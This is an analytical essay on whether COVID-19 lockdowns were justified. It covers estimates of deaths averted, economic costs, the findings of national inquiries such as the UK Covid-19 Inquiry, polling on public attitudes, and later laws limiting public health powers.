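The UK approved three COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020 and January 2021, and by July 2021 about half its population had received two doses. People who avoided the virus that winter could expect to be protected if they caught it later. The case for strict measures was therefore stronger in January 2021, just before most vulnerable people were vaccinated, than it had been the previous summer, when nobody knew whether a vaccine would work. It weakened quickly after that, because restrictions increasingly protected people who had already been offered a vaccine.

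The Nordic figures complicate this argument. Denmark, Finland and Norway limited the spread of the virus until most people were vaccinated, and they lifted their last restrictions in early 2022, yet all three then had substantial excess deaths. Forthun and colleagues suggest that precautions in these three countries had kept some frail people alive who then died in 2021 and 2022, while many of Sweden's frailest people had died in 2020. Infections also rose sharply once the restrictions ended.

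If that is right, part of the three countries' gain was that some people died later than they otherwise would have. Someone who would have died in April 2020 but instead died in the autumn of 2022 lived another two and a half years, a gain that doesn't show up in a three-year death total. Supporters of lockdowns should count those years, but not as whole lives saved.

### The costs of orders and the costs of fear

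The harms of lockdowns are hard to estimate for the same reason as their benefits. A restaurant might have been empty in April 2020 because the government had closed it or because nobody wanted to eat there.

*Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) tried to separate the effect of shutdown orders from that of people's own choices, using mobile-phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. It compared similar businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where only one side had a shutdown order. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. More people stayed away where more people nearby had died, which suggests that fear was a reason.

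Lifting the orders didn't raise activity much either. Chicago Booth, the business school where both economists worked, reports that activity fell by 8% when governments imposed stay-at-home orders and rose by only 5% when they repealed them. The two economists later extended the work to later periods and found that the effect of orders was still modest, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

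These results probably understate the harm done by lockdown orders. Visits to shops reveal little about factories, and comparing places on either side of a border misses the effect of an order that frightens people on both sides. Some harms also have little to do with fear. Frightened families can keep their own children at home, but only officials can close a school, so officials bear more responsibility for the learning lost to closures. The same goes for bans on visiting relatives in nursing homes, and for the loss of liberty itself.

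People on both sides tend to consider voluntary behaviour only when it helps their case. Critics say people would have protected themselves without a lockdown, but blame the lockdown for the whole recession. Defenders blame the recession on fear, but credit the lockdown with all the lives that people saved by staying home out of fear. If people stayed home mostly out of fear, lockdown orders deserve less credit for the lives saved and less blame for the recession.

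The findings don't settle whether to impose a lockdown, and Syverson cautions that they don't show lockdowns are ineffective. People who stay home to protect themselves have less reason to consider the strangers they might infect, so voluntary caution can fall short of what would be best for everyone.

### Putting a price on the lives

To compare deaths with money, economists use the value of a statistical life. They look at how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher risk, and scale that up to one death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

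Ruhm applied this method to the deaths that strict rules averted in the United States. The low estimate is $1.3 trillion, for 271,000 lives valued at $4.7 million each, and the high estimate is $5.2 trillion, for 447,000 lives valued at $11.6 million each. These totals equal 6% and 22% of American GDP in 2021. The value placed on a life accounts for more of the range than the uncertainty about how many deaths were averted, since the highest value is about two and a half times the lowest. Most of the people who died were old, so the total depends heavily on whether a death at 85 should count for as much as a death at 40.

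This total counts only the benefits. Ruhm offers it as a benchmark for judging the harms, including the loss of liberty, and doesn't subtract them. But a verdict on lockdowns depends more on how many of the averted deaths are attributed to them than on the value assigned to a life. Herby, Jonung and Hanke estimate that lockdowns averted between 4,000 and 16,000 American deaths in the spring of 2020. Using Ruhm's values for a life, those lives are worth between $19 billion and $186 billion, and even the higher figure is less than three days of American output.

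The two calculations cover different periods and measures, so they don't contradict each other. But lockdowns could have been worth weeks or months of lost output if they prevented as many deaths as Ruhm estimates, and almost none if they prevented as few as the meta-analysis estimates.

### Macedo and Lee's case that officials neglected the costs

In a Boston Review essay, Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee accuse American officials of "tunnel vision", meaning that the officials concentrated on slowing the virus and ignored their policies' other effects. They also make their case in the book *In Covid's Wake* (2025).

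The best part of the critics' case doesn't depend on hindsight, because experts had warned about the costs years before. In a 2006 paper, the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson and his colleagues wrote that measures lasting weeks or months could have devastating social and economic effects. That year the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, predicted that officials in a crisis would face pressure to use unproven measures without considering their side effects. In September 2019 a centre at Johns Hopkins University urged governments to assess the social and economic consequences of each measure before adopting it.

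Macedo and Lee also examine who bore the burden of lockdowns. About a third of American workers had jobs classed as essential, and they kept going to work and catching the virus. Many low-paid service workers lost their jobs, as unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020. The officials, academics and journalists who shaped the policy could mostly work from home. Emergency room visits fell by more than 40% in early 2020, and cancer screening dropped sharply. The federal government spent over $5 trillion on relief, which limits what it can afford in the next crisis.

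They believe the country got little in return for its lockdowns. By April 2021, when every adult could get a vaccine, Democratic states had kept stricter rules than Republican ones for almost a year, yet their death rates were nearly the same. Death rates diverged only later, and by January 2023 mortality was almost 30% higher in Republican-leaning states, where fewer people had been vaccinated.

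Ruhm's work is a strong reply to this comparison. Macedo and Lee count deaths from the start of the pandemic, so the early disaster around New York makes the Democratic states look worse. They adjusted for age, obesity, urbanization and health insurance, but not for where the virus arrived first. Ruhm counted from July 2020 and found fewer excess deaths in strict states in almost every month, with one of the largest gaps in the second half of 2020, before vaccines were widely available. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that policy differences had no effect until the vaccines came. But Macedo and Lee can answer that Ruhm, too, found little benefit from closures, the measures they object to most.

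Herby, Jonung and Hanke's use of the older pandemic plans is also open to challenge. As they point out, the World Health Organization still recommended closing schools and workplaces in an extraordinarily severe influenza pandemic, even though it considered the evidence weak in 2019. The evidence was weak because nobody had tested the measures properly, which doesn't show that they fail. Given Imperial College's forecast, a governor in March 2020 could reasonably have decided not to wait for better studies.

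One objection to Macedo and Lee's account of the costs is that they blame policy for harm the virus would have caused anyway. Goolsbee and Syverson's results suggest that most of the drop in customers would have happened without any orders, and many patients probably stayed away from hospitals because they were afraid of catching the virus there. Macedo and Lee accept that unemployment would have risen anyway, but they note that twentieth-century pandemics brought no comparable spike. That is weak evidence, because the economy and people's ability to stay at home had changed so much since then. Their case is stronger for schools, which in some states stayed closed long after businesses had reopened.

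The charge of neglect doesn't depend on who is right about the number of deaths. A governor who believed that a lockdown was saving thousands of lives still had reason to ask, before each renewal, what harm another month would do, and to whom.

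## What official inquiries concluded

Official inquiries in several countries have asked whether governments neglected the harm caused by the precautions, as Macedo and Lee charge, and whether they acted too late or kept the precautions in place too long. An inquiry with legal powers can read ministers' private messages and question them about what they knew on a particular day, so it is well placed to judge a decision by what was known at the time. But to estimate what would have happened under a different policy, it relies on the same disputed models and comparisons as everyone else, and on the experts it chooses to hear.

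### Who sat, and what they could demand

| Review | Main report | Who appointed it | Who led it | Could it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's Corona Commission | February 2022 | Social Democrat-led government | Mats Melin, a former senior judge | No |
| Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry | October 2024 | Labor government | A former senior official, an epidemiologist and a health economist | No |
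| New Zealand's Royal Commission, phase one | November 2024 | Labour government | Tony Blakely, an epidemiologist | Yes |
| US House Select Subcommittee | December 2024 | Republican majority in the House | Brad Wenstrup, a Republican congressman | Yes |
| UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Module 2 | November 2025 | Conservative government | Baroness Hallett, a retired judge | Yes |
| New Zealand's Royal Commission, phase two | 2026 | National-led coalition | Grant Illingworth, a barrister | Yes |

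The British inquiry's legal powers made a difference. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving it Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages, and lost. New Zealand's second panel could have summoned the former prime minister Jacinda Ardern and three of her ministers to testify in public, but it did not insist when they declined in 2025. The Australian panel could not summon anyone, and its terms of reference excluded decisions the states had made on their own. It therefore couldn't rule on Melbourne's lockdowns, which totalled 262 days.

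The American panel was the most openly partisan. It had nine Republican members and seven Democrats, and the Democrats published their own report. The majority's conclusions largely suited the party that ran the panel, which is a reason to give them less weight. A finding is more convincing when it is unwelcome to whoever commissioned the review. Johnson set the terms of reference for the inquiry that later condemned his government, and the coalition that replaced Labour in New Zealand received a report that found Labour's response slow but balanced.

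### Britain's verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry divided its work into ten modules. Module 2 covers the decisions of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments from January 2020 to May 2022. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) puts UK deaths linked to COVID-19 at 230,000. The overall verdict of Hallett, the inquiry's chair, on the four governments was "too little, too late".

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett defends the first lockdown but blames the four governments for needing one. They knew early in 2020 that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, and that the country couldn't test and trace on the scale required. She calls February 2020 "a lost month". By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated, and advisers warned of deaths on a scale that no government could tolerate. Judging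 the decision by what was known at the time, Hallett finds that the governments locked down on 23 March in the "genuine and reasonable belief" that they had to, but that "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice".

Hallett also finds that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. In her view, restrictions before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary, but once the government had reached that date with the virus spreading unchecked, it should have locked down at once. She says that the Inquiry does not advocate national lockdowns, "far from it".

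Her criticism of the autumn of 2020 is harsher, because by then governments had better data, more tests and ample warning of a second wave. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* sets out what each government did:

- England lifted most restrictions on 4 July, although advisers had called this high-risk, and then relied on weak local rules. Hallett thinks that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the November lockdown or conceivably prevented it.
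- Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October.
- Northern Ireland chose four weeks of restrictions when its advisers wanted six. It let them lapse for a week in the middle, and cases rose by 25%.
- Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

Hallett calls the repetition of the spring's failings "inexcusable". The Inquiry risks hindsight bias when it says in 2025 that a wave was foreseeable in 2020. Dated documents partly reduce this risk. The Welsh advice of 5 October, for example, was written before the deaths, so the evidence that they were foreseeable doesn't depend on witnesses' memories. The comparison with Scotland is weaker evidence, because four neighbouring countries are a small sample and they differed in many other ways.

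Governments did better in 2021, when they delayed reopening to give the vaccination programme time, but Hallett thinks they still took a risk in the second half of that year. More than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, after the Omicron variant arrived, and she says the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well. The Inquiry's summary contains no finding that a lockdown lasted too long.

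### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known claim is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from the evidence of Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College London modeller, and a paper by Knock and colleagues. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the model's estimate of deaths under the earlier lockdown from the actual number. The two figures imply about 48,000 actual deaths, compared with 25,000 under the earlier lockdown.

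In February 2026, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for stating that modelling had "established" the reduction, since no model can do that. Its letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions.

The regulator's other, more important objection is that the summary presented the 23,000 as the effect of moving the lockdown from 23 March to 16 March. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In the model, people start working from home and avoiding crowds around 9 March, and the legal order follows a week later. Some of the 23,000 would have lived because of the earlier advice, and the figure can't show how many. The difficulty of separating the effects of voluntary measures from those of legal orders also divides researchers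 over lockdowns in general.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive and promised stricter checks on later summaries. He pointed out that the main report uses more careful wording, and that Hallett had relied on all the evidence before her, which included a consensus for locking down a week earlier. On the voluntary measures, he replied that the academic paper had not made its scenario clear and that the clarification "does not change the position". He is right about the broader finding that acting a week sooner would have saved many lives, but the correction invalidates the claim that a lockdown order a week earlier would by itself have saved 23,000 people.

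Lockdown critics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A writer in UnHerd (2025) said the terms of reference and the choice of witnesses had predetermined the Inquiry's conclusion, and complained that it had ignored peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality despite costing more than £200 million.

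The complaint about witnesses is partly fair, because a consensus among witnesses depends on whom an inquiry invites. Heneghan did testify, however, in 2023. The meta-analysis that critics usually cite against Hallett left out studies of timing, so it can't refute her claim about one week's delay.

Heneghan has also objected to the Inquiry's cautious wording. In *Lockdown Redux*, Honigsbaum reports, with some sympathy, Heneghan's argument that words such as "might" and "may" show that Hallett was offering hypotheses, not evidence. Heneghan would have preferred a proper investigation of how the virus spread between people. That would have been valuable, but any claim about what would have happened otherwise needs a "might", including the claim that an earlier lockdown would have achieved nothing.

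Some opponents of lockdowns had earlier said that the Inquiry supported their view. An article in UnHerd (2024) called its first report, on preparedness, a "wholesale attack on the lockdown approach itself". Both readings have some basis, because Hallett thinks that governments should have prepared well enough to avoid a lockdown but, having failed to, should have ordered one sooner.

### Costs, care homes and children

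Hallett largely agrees with the critics that governments neglected the harms of their precautions. She found that none of the four governments had adequately considered how a lockdown would affect society, jobs and the economy, or how closing schools would affect children's education and health. They entered the first lockdown without a plan for leaving it. She recommends formal assessments of how emergency decisions affect children, as well as time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament about them.

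The way ministers received advice helps explain the neglect. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, records that SAGE, the British government's emergency scientific committee, met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists. Its advice was "limited to scientific matters", so ministers could follow it closely and still hear little about lost schooling or failed businesses unless someone else raised them.

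In its care report, published on 20 October 2026, the Inquiry came closer to calling a precaution excessive. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reports that restrictions on visiting did "immense" harm. But the Inquiry also accused governments of protecting care homes too little. More than 43,000 residents died with COVID-19 between March 2020 and July 2022, and the Inquiry called social care "something of an afterthought" to protecting hospitals.

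According to a summary by the mathematician Kit Yates (2026), English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes between 17 March and 15 April 2020, many patients across the UK were not tested, and England, Wales and Northern Ireland did not at first advise homes to isolate all of them. So families could be shut out of homes that were taking in patients who might be infected. A relative who is angry about this may think the government restricted the wrong people, rather than that it was too cautious overall.

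The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has yet to publish its findings on children. Its newest report, from November 2026, covers testing and contact tracing, and the Inquiry expects to keep publishing reports until 2027 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026). The Module 2 report faults ministers for how they decided to close schools, but it doesn't settle how long the closures should have lasted. Britain therefore still has no official verdict on school closures, the precaution for which researchers have the best evidence of harm.

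### Where reviewers said "too long"

Reviewers in countries that had kept the virus out were more willing to say that measures lasted longer than needed. New Zealand's first panel credited the elimination strategy with keeping deaths very low, but found that some vaccine mandates had applied too widely and for too long. The second panel looked more closely at 2021 and 2022. Political opponents of the government that imposed the measures had commissioned it, but its main finding on length was only that measures in Auckland had lasted six days too long.

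The Australian panel likewise accepted that leaders had to act in early 2020 before they had good evidence. It criticised them for not explaining their reasons and for being slow to weigh the wider harm as they learned more. It concluded that trust had fallen so far that Australians would probably not accept many of the same measures again. Australia's response had this effect even though it was successful, with far fewer deaths per head than in Britain or the United States. The panel attributed the public's reluctance to poor explanations and heavy-handed rules rather than to people forgetting the danger.

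The House subcommittee was the most severe. Its Republican majority concluded that prolonged lockdowns had done "immeasurable harm" to the economy and to Americans' health, especially that of the young, and that science had never justified prolonged school closures. It also criticised a teachers' union's influence on federal guidance about reopening. The best evidence it added was testimony from Anthony Fauci, the government's most prominent adviser on infectious disease, who said the six-foot distancing rule "sort of just appeared". The rule had kept many pupils at home, so its weak basis matters even to someone who distrusts the panel's motives.

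### Whether anyone said "never"

None of the six reviews concluded that governments should have let the virus spread without restrictions. The House subcommittee came closest to rejecting particular measures outright, finding no sound basis for mask mandates or the six-foot rule. It criticized "prolonged" lockdowns and school closures, which does not rule out short ones. It also praised President Trump's early travel restrictions for saving lives. Trump's own party led the panel and had an obvious reason to praise him, but the praise still implies that some early restrictions were right.

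Sweden's commission made the strongest case for doing without a lockdown. It judged that relying mainly on advice had been fundamentally correct because people kept more of their freedom, and it was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. Critics of lockdowns often leave out the commission's other finding, that Sweden had done too little in February and March 2020. The commission said that travellers returning from Alpine ski resorts should have quarantined at home, and that indoor places such as restaurants and shopping centres should have been temporarily closed.

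The Swedish and British reviews therefore agree about early 2020 more than their countries' reputations suggest. Both concluded that their governments should have acted faster while cases were few, and that a long lockdown was best avoided. But Hallett thinks that Britain had to lock down once it had missed the chance to act early, while the Swedish commission accepted a response that never included a stay-at-home order.

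Each country's experience of the pandemic probably explains much of why its reviewers emphasized "too late" or "too long". Britain and Sweden had large first waves, and their reviewers focused on the weeks when those waves began. Australia and New Zealand had few deaths to explain, so the later burdens stood out. Outcome bias would produce this pattern, but so would each panel correctly identifying its own government's worst mistake. The United States had both a very high death toll and very long school closures, and which of the two reviewers emphasized followed party lines.

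### Officials who had second thoughts

Some people who made or advised on these decisions have since said they gave too little weight to the harms. The clearest admission came from Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health until the end of 2021. At a public discussion in summer 2023 organised by Braver Angels, a group that brings political opponents together, he said public health officials had attached "infinite value" to stopping the disease and saving a life, and "zero value" to whether this upended people's lives, ruined the economy or kept children out of school. He called this a mistake and added that officials had thought mainly about New York and other big cities, not about places where the virus was rarer.

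The admission is more credible because it went against Collins's own record. In October 2020, three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for protecting the vulnerable and letting everyone else return to normal life. Collins urged colleagues to produce a "devastating" rebuttal. But his admission described how officials had reasoned, and he didn't say that a better weighing of harms would have ruled out every lockdown.

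Rishi Sunak, Britain's finance minister in 2020, made a similar complaint to The Spectator in August 2022, saying that the government had given scientists too much power and that ministers were not supposed to acknowledge trade-offs in public. He was then campaigning to lead a party in which many members had come to dislike the lockdowns, so he stood to gain by distancing himself from the lockdowns. But Hallett's finding that ministers never properly examined the wider effects supports the substance of his complaint.

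In November 2022 Karl Lauterbach, Germany's health minister, said that closing nurseries had not been medically appropriate and that, given what was known by then, closures on that scale would have been unnecessary. Lauterbach had been among the country's best-known advocates of strict measures, though he became minister only in December 2021. He was judging in hindsight, so he conceded less than Collins did. A minister who weighed every cost in 2020 could still have closed the nurseries, not knowing how little they spread the virus.

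## What the public says, and what legislatures and voters did

Collins and Lauterbach came to doubt some of the precautions, but in retrospective polls, majorities of Britons and Americans still endorse most of the measures, including school closures. The backlash comes from a minority. In the United States that minority is large and belongs mostly to one party, and it has changed the law and who leads the country's health agencies.

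### Britain: more critics, still outnumbered

YouGov's overnight survey *Two thirds of Britons say it's going to be easy to follow* found that 93% of Britons backed the first lockdown when Boris Johnson announced it in March 2020, including 76% who backed it strongly. A few weeks later, YouGov's *Half think the measures are about right, for now* found that 52% of Britons thought the restrictions were about right, 38% wanted them to be stricter and 5% thought they were too strict.

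YouGov's *While the public say the Conservatives handled the pandemic badly* reports that the share who thought the government had been too strict had risen from 5% to 22% by March 2025. But 35% still said it had not been strict enough, and 33% said it had got the balance about right. On individual measures, 71% said the national lockdowns were the right decision, and 66% said the same of closing schools to most pupils. Among people who had school-age children at the time, 61% said closing schools was right. Half now call Eat Out to Help Out a mistake. This government subsidy for restaurant meals in August 2020, which encouraged people to mix, was the least cautious policy and the only one that more people rejected than endorsed.

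Half of voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, said the government had been too strict. Half of Conservative voters thought it had struck the right balance, and Labour voters most often said it had been too lenient.

Differently worded questions give similar results. UnHerd's *Three years on* (2023) reported a poll of 10,000 voters in which 27% agreed and 54% disagreed that "In retrospect, lockdowns were a mistake". UnHerd has published many critics of lockdowns, so it had no obvious reason to want that result. In November 2025, YouGov's *Do you think the UK government's initial response to COVID‑19* (2025) asked 7,507 adults whether the initial response had been too quick, too slow or about right. 6% said too quick and 63% said too slow. Hallett's report had come out the day before, and the headlines may have raised the 63% figure. The question also covers only the start of the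 pandemic, and someone could think the government locked down too late in March 2020 but kept later restrictions for too long.

### The United States: a party divide

Americans have changed their minds more than Britons have. In April 2020, two-thirds of 4,917 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, worried more that states would lift restrictions too quickly than too slowly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most Americans worry states will lift coronavirus constraints too quickly, survey finds*. Pew later asked twice whether there should have been more or fewer restrictions on public activity. *People in Advanced Economies Say Their Society Is More Divided* (Devlin, Fagan and Connaughton, 2021) reports the first results, and *5 Years Later* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports the second.

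| There should have been... | February 2021 (2,596 adults) | October 2024 (9,593 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| more restrictions | 56% | 18% |
| about the same | 17% | 44% |
| fewer restrictions | 26% | 38% |

The second survey asked about restrictions in the respondent's own area, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the largest change was a sharp fall in the share who wanted more restrictions, and most of the lost share went to "about right". Critics of the restrictions gained 12 points but remained a minority.

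Much of the remaining disagreement is partisan. In the 2024 survey, 62% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats said their area should have had fewer restrictions. 55% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats said their local public schools had stayed closed for too long.

Other American polls look more favorable to the precautions, partly because their questions were different. In spring 2024, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2024) asked 1,017 adults whether each of four policies had been "generally a good idea". Majorities said yes to each: 70% for masks in shops and businesses, 65% for vaccine requirements for health workers, 63% for closing indoor dining and 56% for closing schools. Only 20% rejected all four. The share who endorsed all four was 71% among Democrats, 44% among independents and 18% among Republicans, although 62% of Republicans endorsed at least one.

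The de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity that co-sponsored the poll and favours keeping such measures available, lists critics' main reasons. Between 84% and 87% of each policy's critics said that it had gone on too long, 75% to 94% cited a lack of personal choice, and 60% to 81% suspected political motives. Respondents could give several reasons, so the poll can't show which mattered most. But the complaints about length help reconcile the polls, because a parent can say both that closing schools was a good idea and that the local school stayed shut for too long.

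Americans have not turned steadily against the closures in hindsight. In March 2025, YouGov found that 60% of 1,134 American adults thought switching schools to remote learning had been the right decision, up from 51% a year earlier. Approval of closing non-essential businesses rose from 40% to 47%. The rise for schools is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

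Later that year, the pollster Lakshya Jain set out to measure the pandemic's lasting damage to the Democratic Party. *The COVID political backlash disappeared* (Jain, 2025) reported that a survey of 1,508 registered voters found no such damage. A majority agreed that school closures had been "largely necessary" to prevent infections. More voters disapproved than approved of how each party had handled COVID-19, but the gap was 6 points for Democrats and 23 for Republicans. *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* (Jain, 2026) includes COVID-19 as one of the four.

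### Australia and New Zealand

About three in ten people in Australia and New Zealand now say that their country overreacted, even though both had few deaths. The *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Community Input Survey* (Wegener, Stolper and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,126 Australians in June 2024 about the federal government's response. Of these, 54% called it appropriate, 29% thought the government had overreacted and 16% thought it had underreacted. The share who agreed that the restrictions were generally "fair and reasonable" fell from 76% in February 2021 to 58% in 2024.

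Melbourne and Sydney went through long lockdowns between those two surveys, and employers and state governments brought in vaccine mandates. The 18-point drop could therefore reflect harsher measures, fading memories of the danger, or both. Australians also disagree about what went wrong. Asked to name anything the government had done poorly, 15% said lockdowns were unnecessary, too harsh or too long, while 12%, asked what it had done well, said the lockdowns were well run and not too long.

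In New Zealand, Verian's *COVID-19’s role in shaping reactions to public health advice* (2024) reported a survey of 1,855 people for the Ministry of Health. Of the respondents, 31% agreed that "The country over-reacted to the threat of COVID-19", 39% that restrictions had done too much harm and should not return, and 66% that the measures had kept people safe.

Some of the irritation had little to do with whether the precautions did more good than harm overall. In 30 long interviews for Verian's *Life since the pandemic* (2023), people objected most to rules that seemed illogical. One older man complained that nobody could check rat and possum traps in a national park during the lockdown, although the trappers worked alone in the bush. Pointless rules like this can make people doubt the sensible ones.

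### Trust, and whether people would comply again

Americans trust scientists and health officials less than they did in spring 2020. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, according to Pew Research Center. Among Republicans it fell from 85% to 61%. Republicans' approval of how public health officials had handled the pandemic fell 58 points in under two years. By October 2024, 79% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans thought those officials had done an excellent or good job.

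More recent declines in trust have causes other than resentment of lockdowns. KFF, a health research organisation, found that the share of Americans who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information on vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. Much of the fall in 2025 came among Democrats, after the vaccine critic Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary and dismissed the CDC's vaccine advisers.

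In Britain, politicians lost more trust than scientists did. Ipsos' *COVID-19 five years on*, a survey of 1,176 people in March 2025, found that 51% thought the pandemic had damaged their trust in the government to do the right thing, while 33% said their trust in scientists had increased.

Most people say they would comply again, though fewer would accept every measure. A British poll of 2,205 people in March 2025 asked how they would respond to a full lockdown in a new pandemic. According to PoliticsHome's *Public Likely To Comply With Lockdown Measures To Halt New Pandemic* (2025), 38% said they would be more likely to comply than in 2020, 36% equally likely and 22% less likely. A majority would support a lockdown of between four and 16 weeks, but support dropped sharply for longer ones. England's longest stay-at-home order lasted about 12 weeks and Auckland's last lockdown about 15, both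 within the 16 weeks that a majority of Britons said they would support.

In Australia, 80% of respondents said they would stay at home if the government ordered a lockdown, including 56% who said they definitely would. But only 47% told Wegener and colleagues that the public in general would follow government advice. People may overestimate their own compliance or underestimate other people's. Either way, answers about a hypothetical lockdown are weak evidence of how people would behave ten weeks into a real one.

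Americans' answers depend heavily on the wording. In the YouGov survey, 55% favoured remote schooling if another serious pandemic occurred, but only 39% told Jain they would support mandatory school closures. The samples and dates differ too, but the word "mandatory" probably accounts for part of the gap. Many people who approve of what the government did in 2020 don't want it to have the power to do the same again.

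### Anger at vaccine mandates is a separate grievance

Many people accepted lockdowns or vaccine mandates but not both, although accounts of the backlash often group the two. In New Zealand, 66% said measures such as masks and lockdowns had been effective, while 55% said the vaccine mandates had been necessary. The gap was widest among the quarter of the population that Verian calls "Careful Considerers", who worry about future variants but prefer to make their own decisions. In this group, 47% thought the measures had worked and only 27% thought the mandates had been necessary.

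The two grievances also produced different protests. Germans were already demonstrating against restrictions in April 2020, eight months before anyone there could get a vaccine. In early 2022, after Auckland's lockdown had ended, protesters camped outside New Zealand's parliament for three weeks, mainly to oppose vaccine mandates. The Canadian lorry drivers who blockaded Ottawa around the same time also mainly opposed mandates.

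Support for vaccine mandates depends on whom they cover. Two-thirds of Americans in the Harvard poll endorsed vaccine requirements for health workers, more than endorsed closing schools. But only 43% told YouGov they would favour requiring vaccinations in a future pandemic, making this the least popular of the five measures it asked about. Britain never required the general public to be vaccinated, and 58% of Britons think it was right not to.

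Mandates may also have done damage that lockdowns did not. The Australian inquiry found that they had led to fewer vaccinations afterwards, against both COVID-19 and other diseases (Jackson, 2024). In Verian's interviews, some New Zealanders who had been unsure about the vaccine said they became more anxious about it when they felt pushed into having it. Only a few people described this, so the interviews can't show how common the reaction was. In the United States, support for requiring schoolchildren to have the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell by 12 points between 2019 and 2023, almost entirely among Republicans. Most Americans still want the requirement, and 80% in Jain's survey opposed ending it.

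### The laws that limit health powers

In March 2023, The Washington Post counted at least 30 American states, nearly all with Republican legislatures, that had passed laws since 2020 limiting public health authority. The news service now called KFF Health News had already counted at least 26 by September 2021. So most of these states acted within 18 months of the first lockdowns, long before researchers had good evidence about what the measures achieved.

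In North Dakota, state officials can no longer order people to wear masks. In Ohio, according to the Post, health officials can't close businesses or schools even if an outbreak is centred there, and the legislature can cancel the state's health orders. Elsewhere, governors need lawmakers' permission to extend an emergency.

Some of these changes are sensible. A governor who must return to the legislature every few weeks has to justify the measure again each time, and even Hallett, who does not oppose lockdowns, wants time limits on emergency powers. Banning a measure outright is much harder to defend, because the next disease may spread differently or kill more children. North Dakota's law also prohibits one of the less burdensome precautions, which Ruhm linked to fewer deaths.

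### How a minority gets its laws

These laws passed even though most Americans thought the restrictions had been about right or too light. Party politics explains most of this. Suppose a state governed by Republicans has 55 Republican voters for every 45 Democrats, and they hold the views Pew found in 2024. About 34 of the Republicans and 7 of the Democrats would think there should have been fewer restrictions. Together they are 41% of all voters, but the 34 Republicans are 62% of their party's voters. A Republican legislator who ignored them would risk losing the next primary election.

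Critics also tend to care more. Someone who lost a business to a closure order may phone a legislator, but few people who thought the restrictions were about right will campaign to keep emergency powers for a future pandemic. In the Pew survey, 56% of Americans agreed that COVID-19 was no longer something to worry about much. Once passed, a limit on emergency powers harms nobody until the next emergency, so there is little pressure to repeal it and it can outlast the anger that produced it.

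In New Zealand, coalition politics gave a small party similar leverage. New Zealand First won about 6% of the vote in 2023 after its leader, Winston Peters, campaigned against the mandates, and the new government needed its support. According to Chris Lynch Media's *Peters says COVID inquiry vindicates critics of mandates and lockdowns*, Peters takes credit for pushing for the second phase of the country's inquiry. The minority got its investigation, but the panel's findings were milder than it wanted.

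### Critics in office

The best-known lockdown critic to gain power is Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford health economist who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration. KFF Health News' *The Covid ‘Contrarians’ Are in Power* describes how President Trump nominated Bhattacharya to lead the National Institutes of Health, and Marty Makary, a surgeon who had also attacked the American response, to run the Food and Drug Administration. The Senate confirmed both in March 2025. Bhattacharya took over the agency that Collins led when Collins called for a "devastating" rebuttal of the declaration.

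In Education Next's *Blame Pandemic-Era School Closures for Earthquakes Roiling Public Health*, the political scientist Paul Peterson argues that prolonged school closures made these appointments possible. He believes that without the closures, the Senate would never have accepted such candidates and Democrats would have lost fewer votes. But he offers no data on votes, and he blames inflation as well as closures for the Democrats' defeat. Trump plausibly favored the appointees for their record as critics of COVID-19 policy, but voters may have elected him for other reasons.

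The anger in Congress hasn't faded. *What were the Covid ‘lockdowns,’ really?* (Kaur, 2026) reports that Republican lawmakers berated Anthony Fauci at a hearing convened by Senator Rand Paul in summer 2026, more than three years after Fauci left government.

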